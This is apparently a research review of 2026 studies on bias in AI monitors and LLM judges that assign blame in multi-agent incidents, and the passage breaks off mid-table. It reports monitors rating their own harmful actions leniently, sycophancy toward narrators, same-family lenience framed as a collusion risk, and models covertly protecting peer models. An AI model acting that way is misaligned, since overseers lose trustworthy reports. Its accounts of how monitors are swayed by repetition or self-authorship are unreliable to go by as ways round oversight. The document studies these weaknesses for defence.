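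*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that author labels had a small overall effect on language models' judgments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each comment was attributed to a human, an AI, a human with AI help, an AI with human help, or nobody. No two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons, and the ratings varied far more by model than by label. The same labels strongly affected the 505 people who rated the comments.

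Newer models may be less influenced by labels than GPT-4o, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both this study and *The Silent Judge*. Its judgments were steady on fallacies but shifted by 22 points on stories. The difference between the tasks seems to matter more. A reader can find a fallacy from the comment alone, so the author's identity adds nothing. Which of two stories is better is a matter of taste, and a judge without firm grounds for choosing may rely on other cues, such as the label. Marioriyad's judges also saw a human label and an LLM label side by side, whereas those of Nahar and colleagues saw one comment and at most one label at a time.

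A monitor that reads two conflicting accounts sees the labels side by side. If a log settles the dispute, the monitor's task resembles finding the fallacy, and the results of Nahar and colleagues are reassuring. If the log is missing, the task resembles choosing between the stories, and labels would then have the most influence on incidents where a wrong verdict is hard to detect.

### Writing style can pull the other way

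These experiments change only the label on a text, so they don't measure how models respond to differences in how people and AI systems write. In *The Silent Judge*, for example, people wrote all of the factual answers, so any LLM label on them was false.

Studies of unlabelled text suggest instead that models can favour text written by LLMs. Marioriyad and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that LLM judges recognise and favour their own output when nobody tells them who wrote it. In other work, models given conflicting passages lean towards the ones an LLM generated. When Germani and Spitale collected ratings without naming an author, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements they had written themselves.

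These findings are compatible, because a model can give a text less credit when it is labelled "written by an LLM" and more credit when it reads like LLM writing. In the case of the deleted records, the operator might type two hurried lines from her phone, while the subagent supplies an orderly timeline with a heading for each step. The monitor could then lean towards her account because of the labels and towards the subagent's because of the prose, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

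If a tester swaps the labels "operator" and "subagent" and leaves both texts unchanged, any change in the verdict comes from the labels. A monitor can pass that test and still favour whichever party writes like a language model. To detect this second bias, a tester would have to keep the labels fixed and rewrite each account in the other's style without changing its content.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

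In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed differences in style by presenting conflicting facts, such as two dates of birth for the same person, in identically formatted tables. They tested 13 models with public weights from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The facts concerned fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not use what they had learned in training to choose between them. The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer, then added a source to each table and measured the change. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

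The models preferred government agencies most, followed by newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Among newspapers, the models favored those with larger circulations, and among social media users, those with more followers. An academic title helped a named individual only slightly.

The ranking did not include AI systems as sources, so it does not show where a subagent would rank. It is consistent with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that language models give little credence to an ordinary person. A monitor might believe an operator more readily if her message came from the "Office of Data Governance" than if it came under her own name.

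The ranking was also easy to overturn by repeating a table. When Schuster and colleagues showed the models a government table once and a conflicting table from a social media user twice, all of the models preferred the user's version, and the average change was 30 percentage points. The change was 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users. When the researchers attributed a single copy to both users, the change was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version.

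Agent transcripts contain a lot of repetition. A subagent's claim that the operator confirmed the deletion may appear in its own message, in the first agent's summary and in a closing status report, while the operator may deny it only once. Under Bayes' rule the copies add no evidence, because they would all exist whether or not the original claim was true. But a monitor with the weakness that Schuster and colleagues found could come to believe the subagent because the claim is repeated, regardless of how much it trusts subagents in general. Telling the models that mere repetition should not influence them reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better in the one small model the researchers tried it on.

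Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which was arguably the correct response to two equally plausible tables. Most models still gave most of the probability to one of the two claims. Without a log, a monitor with the same tendency would blame one side for the deleted records, even though the two accounts alone justify no verdict.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The stated preference matched the model's behaviour in 139 of 195 combinations of model and comparison, and significantly contradicted it in 38. So asking a monitor whether it trusts operators more than subagents is not enough to establish which it will believe.

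All of these experiments gave models a label and no track record. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) instead gave them information about an unlabelled partner's reliability. Each of its 324 scenarios specifies how reliable the partner is under various conditions, and the costs of relying on the partner, checking its work or taking over. The model makes three decisions, with feedback between them. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best available action all three times in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 56 to 82% of scenarios.

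The weaker models usually noticed the evidence but responded to it badly. In one scenario, a partner had just succeeded and keeping the existing contract was cheapest, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought a more protective contract, then an even more protective one if the partner failed. They also paid for tests that could not have changed their next decision.

These results suggest that at least one recent model can adjust its trust almost exactly as the evidence warrants when someone supplies the relevant rates, but in most incidents nobody has those rates. Chu and Huang paired some scenarios so that only the partner's history or the underlying process differed. No pair differed only in whether the partner was a person or an AI system, so that label might still influence a model even when it can see the partner's good track record.

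### Who gets the blame for an ambiguous failure?

A monitor can believe everything an operator says and still conclude that her instructions caused the failure. The experiment that comes closest to testing blame assignment is the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, introduced in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It was built to look for the actor-observer asymmetry, a bias psychologists have described in people, in which actors blame circumstances for their failures and observers blame the actor. For example, someone who arrives late tends to blame the traffic, while those who were waiting blame the latecomer.

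The benchmark consists of 200 short records of a task that went wrong. In half of them, a human gives an AI agent a task, and in the rest, one agent plans and another carries out the plan. GPT-5.1 wrote all the records, with instructions to leave the true cause open. In one example, an agent asks another to "clean up the code", and the second agent removes unused imports and functions. The request may have been too vague, or perhaps the second agent should have asked what it meant.

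Each model judged every record twice, once in the role of the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one, such as vague instructions or a limitation of the environment. There are 100 records of each kind, so the numbers below are also percentages.

| Records | Model | Blamed the agent in both roles | Blamed outside causes in both roles | Excused the agent as actor, blamed it as observer | The reverse | Flip rate |
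|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and agent | GPT-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| | GPT-5 | 72 | 5 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 79 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 51 | 16 | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| | QwQ-32B | 74 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Two agents | GPT-5.1 | 42 | 32 | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| | GPT-5 | 33 | 34 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 32 | 40 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
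| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 32 | 36 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| | QwQ-32B | 28 | 43 | 25 | 4 | 29 |

The asymmetry appears in every row. Chance may explain some of the changed verdicts, since a model can answer the same ambiguous question differently on a second run. But chance should produce about as many changes in each direction, and the models excused the agent as actor far more often than the reverse. Subtracting the reverse cases leaves a directional bias of 13 to 26 points on the records with two agents and 4 to 25 points on the records with a human.

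Li and colleagues also tested the effect on failures with a known cause. They used financial questions and database queries that a system answers in two steps, first retrieving evidence and then working out the answer. A failure was the answering agent's fault if the retrieved evidence was complete, and had an outside cause if it was incomplete. Three models judged these cases from both roles, and their verdicts differed between roles in 18 to 53% of cases. Each case had one correct verdict, so at least one verdict was wrong whenever the two differed. However, the prompts for this test asked for a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer, which told the models what attitude to take as well as which role they had. Li and colleagues then trained a small model, ReTAS, to give the same verdict from both roles.

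The column for blaming the agent in both roles gives more direct evidence on whether models believe people over other AI systems. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 records with a human and in 42 of those with two agents. The other five models also did this more often in records with a human (51 to 83) than in records with two agents (28 to 33). Li and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to side with the user.

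They may be right, but the numbers do not establish it. The records have no correct answer to compare against, so nobody can say that 94 is too many. If agents were at fault in nearly all of these failures, GPT-5.1 would have judged the failures well and Qwen3-4B badly.

This is plausible given how GPT-5.1 wrote the records. The prompt for the human cases asked for a user whose request was "casual but valid" and an agent that would "happily fail" by giving a response that was technically correct but wrong for what the user wanted. A fair reader could easily conclude that the agent should have understood the request or asked about it. GPT-5.1 was also judging its own scenarios, which may have raised its figure, but this cannot explain why the other models leaned the same way.

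An external verdict doesn't necessarily blame the human, because it covers anything outside the agent, including the user's vague instructions, missing data and technical limits. A model could therefore reject an external verdict for reasons unrelated to protecting people.

Most importantly, the two groups contain different incidents, not the same incidents with one party relabeled, so the drop from 94 to 42 combines the effect of the label with the effects of every other difference between the stories. Having each model play two roles does not separate these effects, because only the model's own position changed and the human remained a human in both.

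None of the experiments described here shows a monitor the same incident twice, with one party labelled as a human in one version and as an AI in the other. A tester could start with the 100 records that include a human, change the user to a second agent, leave every other word alone, and ask GPT-5.1 again. If it still blamed the original agent in about 94 cases, the high figure was due to the incidents themselves, whereas a fall towards 42 would mean it was due to the human label.

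## Does the verdict change when the narrator, or the monitor itself, is a party?

The labels "operator" and "subagent" identify the kind of party a monitor is judging. A transcript can also show how that party is connected to the monitor. The operator may be the person asking for the verdict, for example if she pastes in the logs and writes that "my agent" deleted her records. The monitor may run on the same model as the subagent, or it may be the agent that did the work. These connections don't change what happened to the records, so they should change the verdict only if they add information missing from the logs.

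### When one speaker becomes "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested the effect of the narrator's position by changing one name. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors in which crowd workers had marked exactly one personal attack, always in the last message. Each argument had two to nine speakers, with an average of three. They gave four models each argument with every speaker under their own username, then with the attacker's username replaced by "Me", and then with each innocent speaker as "Me" in turn. They changed the name beside the messages and in the list of possible answers, but not the messages themselves. They also repeated every test without the final message, which contained the attack.

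The models answered three questions, which happen to match the monitor's three decisions about the deleted records. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models detected the attack or named the attacker.

| Question | Attack visible? | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Innocent speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | Yes | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
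| | No | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| Who made the attack? | Yes | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| | No | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Yes | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| | No | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |

Calling the attacker "Me" hardly affected whether the models noticed an attack. But when the attack was in plain view, the label made them 6.5 points less likely to identify the attacker and 8.2 points less likely to blame that person. When the attack was hidden, they were 9.9 points less likely to blame the attacker. A monitor with this bias would still report the attack but would more often blame someone else.

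Blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7% even when the model had correctly detected a visible attack, so the lighter blame doesn't come from overlooking the attack. It also doesn't matter much that the crowd workers marked attacks rather than fault. An attacker may have had good reason to snap, so a model may be right to blame the other speaker, but it should then do so regardless of which speaker is called "Me".

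The label "Me" could itself count as evidence, since people who bring a quarrel to others for judgement may tend to be in the right. Farzi and colleagues note that in a large collection of such stories from Reddit, narrators are less often judged at fault than the other people involved. A small shift in the narrator's favour might therefore be reasonable when the attack is hidden. This does not justify the errors of Llama-3.1-8B, which was shown the attack and only had to identify who wrote it. It named the attacker 76.2% of the time when the attacker appeared under a username and 52.1% of the time when the attacker appeared as "Me".

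Farzi and colleagues also report a corruption rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that turn wrong when the attacker becomes "Me". For blame, this was 26.8% with the attack visible and 40.6% with it hidden. These rates are easy to misread because they leave out verdicts that change from wrong to right. If the models started with 66.7 correct verdicts in every 100, a 26.8% corruption rate means they lost about 18. The overall drop was 8, so about 10 verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. Roughly 28% of all verdicts therefore changed, and the directional bias was about 8 points.

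Many of the other flips are probably noise, since the researchers used a setting that lets a model give different answers to the same prompt. "Me" made no difference on average to answers about whether a hidden attack had occurred, but 17.1% of the correct answers turned wrong.

### Which models protected the narrator?

The four models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The first four columns of figures below show how often each model blamed the attacker, and the last two show how often it blamed "Me" when "Me" was innocent. All figures are percentages.

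| Model | Visible, username | Visible, "Me" | Hidden, username | Hidden, "Me" | Innocent "Me" blamed, visible | Innocent "Me" blamed, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 30.3 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 77.9 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 25.1 |

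A judge that picked names at random would blame the attacker 36.1% of the time. Llama's rate was well below that, at 24.9%, so it was avoiding "Me" rather than guessing. This avoidance also gave Llama the lowest rate of false accusations against "Me", which could be mistaken for better judgment in the table. Mistral blamed "Me" comparatively often, whether "Me" was guilty or innocent.

The blame that gpt-4.1-mini assigned barely changed. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference between models to training. That seems more likely than a better judge having less use for the label, though four models are too few to be confident. gpt-4.1-mini was the most accurate of the four with usernames, but hiding the attack removed most of its advantage, and its verdicts still changed by only one point.

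Most of the apparent improvement in verdicts from making an innocent speaker "Me" is an artefact. If the model avoids blaming "Me" in a two-person conversation, the attacker is the only person left to blame. The gain in those conversations was 13.1 points with the attack visible and 16.2 with it hidden. It shrank as the number of speakers rose, and with six speakers it was −0.7 points with the attack visible and 1.1 with it hidden, because ruling out "Me" still left five candidates.

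When the dispute is between one operator and one subagent, there is no one else to blame, so any reluctance to blame the narrator makes the monitor more likely to blame the other party. If the narrator is innocent in every test case, this bias would look like good judgement.

The experiment used English-language quarrels from one website, always placed the attack at the end, and tested four small or mid-sized models that are far behind those available in late 2026. But research on other material points the same way. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares the judgements of seven models on identical posts from two Reddit forums, one about personal conflicts and one about unpopular opinions. The verdicts differed systematically depending on whether the person being judged was also the person the model was addressing. Emotional context increased sycophancy,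 the tendency to side with the person being addressed. On the personal conflicts, it raised Gemini's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. This matters for monitors because an operator who has just lost years of customer records is unlikely to write in a neutral tone.

In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 responses to ambiguous social situations told in the first person, and in 7 of 36 responses to those told in the third. The gap was widest in situations between teachers and students, where models sided with the narrator in 4 of 9 first-person responses and no third-person ones, which hints that rank may matter. With numbers this small, chance could account for either gap, and the situations were comparable but not identical.

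These experiments either give the model a shared transcript or let one person tell the whole story, but the deleted records involve two rival accounts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, with a set of 60 disputes over matters such as loans, inheritances and overhanging trees. For each dispute, the researchers fixed the facts and wrote one paragraph from each party's point of view. They then swapped which party was "me" and which was "them", and which paragraph came first. They treat siding with the user as a failure to ignore irrelevant information, namely who is asking. One could easily swap the operator's and the subagent's statements in the same way.

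### When the monitor grades its own earlier turn

A monitor can also be a party itself. Developers often ask a coding agent to review the change it has just written, or ask an assistant whether the action it proposes is safe. This takes little effort because the developer only has to add a question to the existing conversation.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' ratings of an action change when the action appears to be their own. Because the experiments test models as monitors, they are more directly relevant than most of the evidence on blame. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code and tool use for correctness or risk, and the researchers varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message,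 and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

The results are clearest for code correctness, because the researchers could check the ratings against test results. The models wrote patches for real software issues, and each patch either passed or failed the project's tests. The researchers scored the monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that rates at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

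The monitor's AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn. This means the monitor misranked about one in a hundred pairs of good and failed patches in the baseline, and about eight and eleven in the other two conditions. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failed patches. Ratings for good patches rose less, perhaps partly because they had less room to rise.

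In the baseline, the model was also rating its own patches, and it separated good from bad almost perfectly, so overlooking the same bug when writing and reviewing the code is not the main cause of the inflated ratings. Follow-up questions also don't simply make any model more lenient. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that presented them as Sonnet's own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own work.

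The full effect seems to require both that the conversation presents the action as the model's own and that the model really did produce it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own output. But ratings also shifted in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, even though the model doing the rating had produced none of the actions.

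In the code-safety tests, the researchers planted comments in the project files that posed as maintainers' notes and asked for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the monitor whether to approve them. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work.

Individual ratings sometimes changed far more than the averages. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave an actual leak a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Changes that large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently help.

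Telling the model who wrote the patch mattered much less. The researchers kept the baseline format and either said that the model had written the patch, said that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. Each model's average ratings across these conditions usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations. They did not test long transcripts, where the software may replace earlier turns with a summary. An agent that has worked all day might still treat its earlier actions as its own, or the summary might make them look like someone else's.

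### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Stating authorship had a clearer effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Writing style can reveal an author, so to remove it, the researchers had ten models choose story elements instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and style. A simple classifier could still tell from these choices which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

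The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing their source. Seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge liked Kimi's selections too. The researchers then controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. After these adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied a good deal, so this average does not rule out self-preference in any particular model.

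In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched selections that a judge had scored about equally when blind. They showed the judge each one under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", each of which was false half the time. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, with the gap ranging from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how well the elements depended on each other. The actual source made no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

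All ten judges favored selections labelled as their own over those labelled as another model's, by between 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their own, and Llama lowered both. GPT-5.5 only lowered the others, so as a monitor it might be fair to itself and too harsh on every other model. No selection was labelled as human, so these results don't show how an operator would have fared.

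### Lenience towards the same family

Anthropic tests its own models for a similar bias. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Claude grades transcripts of an AI system behaving unacceptably, for example by misleading a user or acting without authorisation. The prompt attributes the same transcript either to an instance of Claude or to another company's leading model. Anthropic had noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to rate transcripts more favourably when they were attributed to Claude, and it treats this bias as a collusion risk. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, but the bias was only 0.1 points out of 10.

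Earlier results are similar. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the bias was under 0.2 points for that model and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

This test is closer to a monitor's job than rating story elements is, since the material is a record of an agent doing something wrong. But it covers only one company's models, and that company ran it. It also relies on stating who wrote the transcript, which had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, even on models that were very lenient towards their own earlier turns. A low score is therefore reassuring about a monitor that reads "this transcript comes from Claude" in a new conversation, but it is little evidence about an agent reviewing itself.

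### Why did stated authorship matter more in one study?

Chae and colleagues found that a few words about authorship affected every judge, while Khullar and colleagues found that similar words had almost no effect. Some of this disagreement disappears when the effects are put on a common scale.

| Source | What the models rated | Shift from stated authorship | Share of the scale's full range |
|---|---|---|---|
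| Chae and colleagues | Story selections | 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals, overall score | 0.20 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure code | Usually under 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 | Under 5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Transcripts of bad behaviour | 0.1 on a ten-point scale | About 1% |

A half-point shift seemed negligible to Khullar and colleagues because the conversation format produced much larger ones. Their ratings could have contained an effect two-thirds the size of the one on story selections, and they could still have described those ratings as tightly clustered. However, they report no consistent lean towards the "self" label, which would be different from scatter of that size.

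The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. A model can work out from the code whether a patch contains an injection flaw, but whether twenty story elements make a tale worth telling is largely a matter of taste. The experiment with "Me" shows the same pattern, with almost no effect on detecting an attack and a substantial one on assigning blame, and the actor-observer results came from deliberately ambiguous failures. The research proposals fit less neatly. Chae and colleagues used them to check that their finding held beyond stories, and the "self" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it does not simply raise every score. Chae and colleagues did not test a task with a verifiable answer.

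Studies disagree about the effect of stated authorship, and whether the model has just produced the material does not explain the disagreement. In the story experiment, the label had the same effect on a judge's own selections as on other models'. Freshness does matter for the lenience that appears without any label, and the studies agree fairly well on this. On average, a model that sees its own unlabelled work in a new conversation gives it no special credit.

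The judges in the story experiment were also newer, mostly from 2026, whereas the ten monitors dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer models might be more sensitive to being told that something is theirs. Anthropic's series gives little support for this, since the bias fell, reappeared in Opus 4.7 and was small again in Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.7 is the only model that both Anthropic and Chae and colleagues examined for this bias, and both found it. Giving the newer judges patches with known test results, labelled "your own" or "another model's", would test this directly.

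### A monitor that shares a model with the subagent

One model could run the first agent, the subagent and the monitor in the case of the deleted records. The experiments suggest that whether the monitor then favours the subagent depends more on the layout of the conversation than on their being the same model.

The company might ask the first agent, at the end of its own conversation, what went wrong. The message that handed the job to the subagent would then be one of the agent's own earlier turns. If the agent changed "archive" to "delete" in that message, it would be grading its own mistake under the conditions that produced the most lenient ratings. The subagent's work would probably reach it as tool output, which Anthropic's interface puts in a "user" message, where the action appeared in the fair baseline. So the agent might judge its own handover leniently and the subagent's deletion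 strictly, even though the same model produced both. Nobody has tested this arrangement.

A separate monitor that reads the whole transcript in a new conversation should be much less biased, whichever model it runs on. If the prompt adds that the subagent is another instance of the monitor, the best available guess is that the rating shifts by at most a few tenths of a point out of ten. A shift that small matters only in close cases. For example, if the monitor reports any conduct it rates at 5 or more for seriousness, a downward shift of 0.1 keeps the subagent from being reported only when its rating would have fallen between 5 and 5.1. Occasional drops from 9 to 0 are a greater danger, and a small average shift can hide them.

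The narrator can also push a monitor towards blaming itself. The PocketOS agent might have been expected to excuse its own earlier turn, but it wrote a "confession" when it reviewed it. One anecdote proves little, but the founder who questioned the agent was also the user, was angry, and was telling the story. The monitors in the self-attribution experiments were given a neutral request for a rating. When the person asking is also the accuser, a model's lenience towards its own actions and its tendency to side with the user work against each other, and the experiments measured them only separately.

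*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in its tests, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved in some way to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or may be imitating human loyalties in their training data.

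The experiments on protection seem at odds with the judges that marked down anything labelled as another language model's. But a low score for a story selection has no consequences for the other model. A finding of fault might, if the company responds by shutting the subagent down, and a monitor could have learned this from its instructions. The experiments tested what models do when another model is under threat, not how they assign blame, so they leave open whether a monitor would also judge that model more leniently. A tester could check by giving a monitor the same incident twice, once with a sentence stating that the agent at fault will be shut down and once without it.

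## Does the monitor check the accounts or repeat them?

If the first agent changed "archive" to "delete" in the case of the deleted records, it is at fault, though nobody has accused it. A monitor that only chooses between the operator's account and the subagent's would get the case wrong, however fairly it treated the labels. It could find the answer only by going through the records.

### How often do models find the party at fault?

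In automated failure attribution, a model reads the transcript of a failed run, then names the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues established the task in 2025 in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and introduced a test set called Who&When. Arslan (2026) reports in *Audit Without Verification* that the best method in that paper named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

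Models have since improved a good deal on that test. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, traced each final result back through the messages that produced it and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 mainly those steps to examine. Simply asking a strong model works about as well. When Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted Claude Opus 5 directly, it named the right agent in 67% of the failures from automatically assembled teams and 82% of those from hand-built ones. It found the right step in 51% and 36%. (The hand-built figures seem to rest on only 28 cases.)

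Longer and more complete records give a less flattering picture:

| Failures | Right party | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps, that failed without anyone planting an error. Always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time, so 52.3% is a modest result. But the task is also hard for people. Two annotators judging the same run agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. Some of the models' answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible.

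Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant to measure the value of a complete record. Its 220 failures include what each agent read as well as what it wrote, along with the setup of the system. Removing everything except the outputs cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%. (The "up to 76%" improvement that the paper advertises is this difference expressed as a relative gain.)

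Even these figures are inflated, because Chen and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, accuracy on the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the party and 26.1% for identifying the step. Luo and colleagues also supplied the correct answers on Who&When, but not on LongRCA.

Planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91.4% of cases from a set of mostly short runs with planted errors, after training on other cases from the same set. With different training data, it found the right step in 35.7% and 27.0% of cases in two groups of natural failures from TraceElephant.

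### What counts as the right party?

LongRCA and TraceElephant can assign responsibility for the same incident differently. Suppose the first agent told the subagent to delete the records, and the subagent did so without asking the operator, even though its instructions required it to confirm any deletion with the operator.

Under the LongRCA rules, the first agent is at fault, because its message already contained the decisive error and the subagent only carried it out. TraceElephant places the failure at the point where it became inevitable. If a later party had an explicit duty to catch the mistake and missed it, that party is responsible, so the subagent could be at fault instead. The two sets assign obligation differently, so a monitor could score well on one and badly on the other even if it read every log correctly.

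### Checking actions without checking claims

A monitor may read the whole transcript without checking the parties' claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and planted one fault in each copy. Some faults, such as skipping an eligibility check before a refund, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often, because the request and reply were the same in both. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs.

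The step-by-step judge did much worse when the fault was in the reply itself. In 50 runs the agent made the customer a promise that nothing in the record supported, and the judge flagged only nine. Each promise was one of four invented sentences, and eight of the nine flagged runs contained the same one. The model is small and fairly old, so a current one may do better. But a monitor with this weakness could verify every database command and still miss that no message supported the subagent's statement "the operator confirmed".

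### An auditor that reads reports

Arslan tested what happens when the monitor relies on accounts. Six AI agents each handled one step of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each agent saw only the information available at its own step. It then filed a report stating whether it was raising an alarm, what kind of anomaly it had found and at which step it suspected the problem began, with a free-text explanation.

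A different model acted as the auditor. It read the six reports and the initial paperwork and named the step where the defect had entered. The agents' reports did not change the goods or the paperwork passed down the chain, so an agent's opinion could reach the auditor only through its report.

Arslan designed the experiment to test a different hypothesis, registered in advance, that telling agents they shared responsibility for raising alarms would reduce alarms more as more companies took part. The results did not support it. The estimated effects were about one percentage point, in opposite directions for the two models that played the agents, and neither differed reliably from zero. The findings about the auditor come from secondary analyses, several of them exploratory, so the replications matter more than they would for a preregistered result.

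In 95% of episodes, the auditor, Qwen3-30B, named a step that some agent had already suspected. This worked tolerably when one of the agents was right. But in 59.5% of the episodes Arslan sorted from chains of GPT-4.1 Mini agents, no agent had suspected the true origin. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of those, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible steps. Given the raw documents from the same episodes, it found the origin in 60.3%. So it could solve most of these cases, and the reports misled it.

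Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so Arslan then deleted only the clause in the reports that gave the suspected step, leaving the alarms, anomaly types and free text in place.

| Model playing the agents | Agents' suspicion | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
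| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
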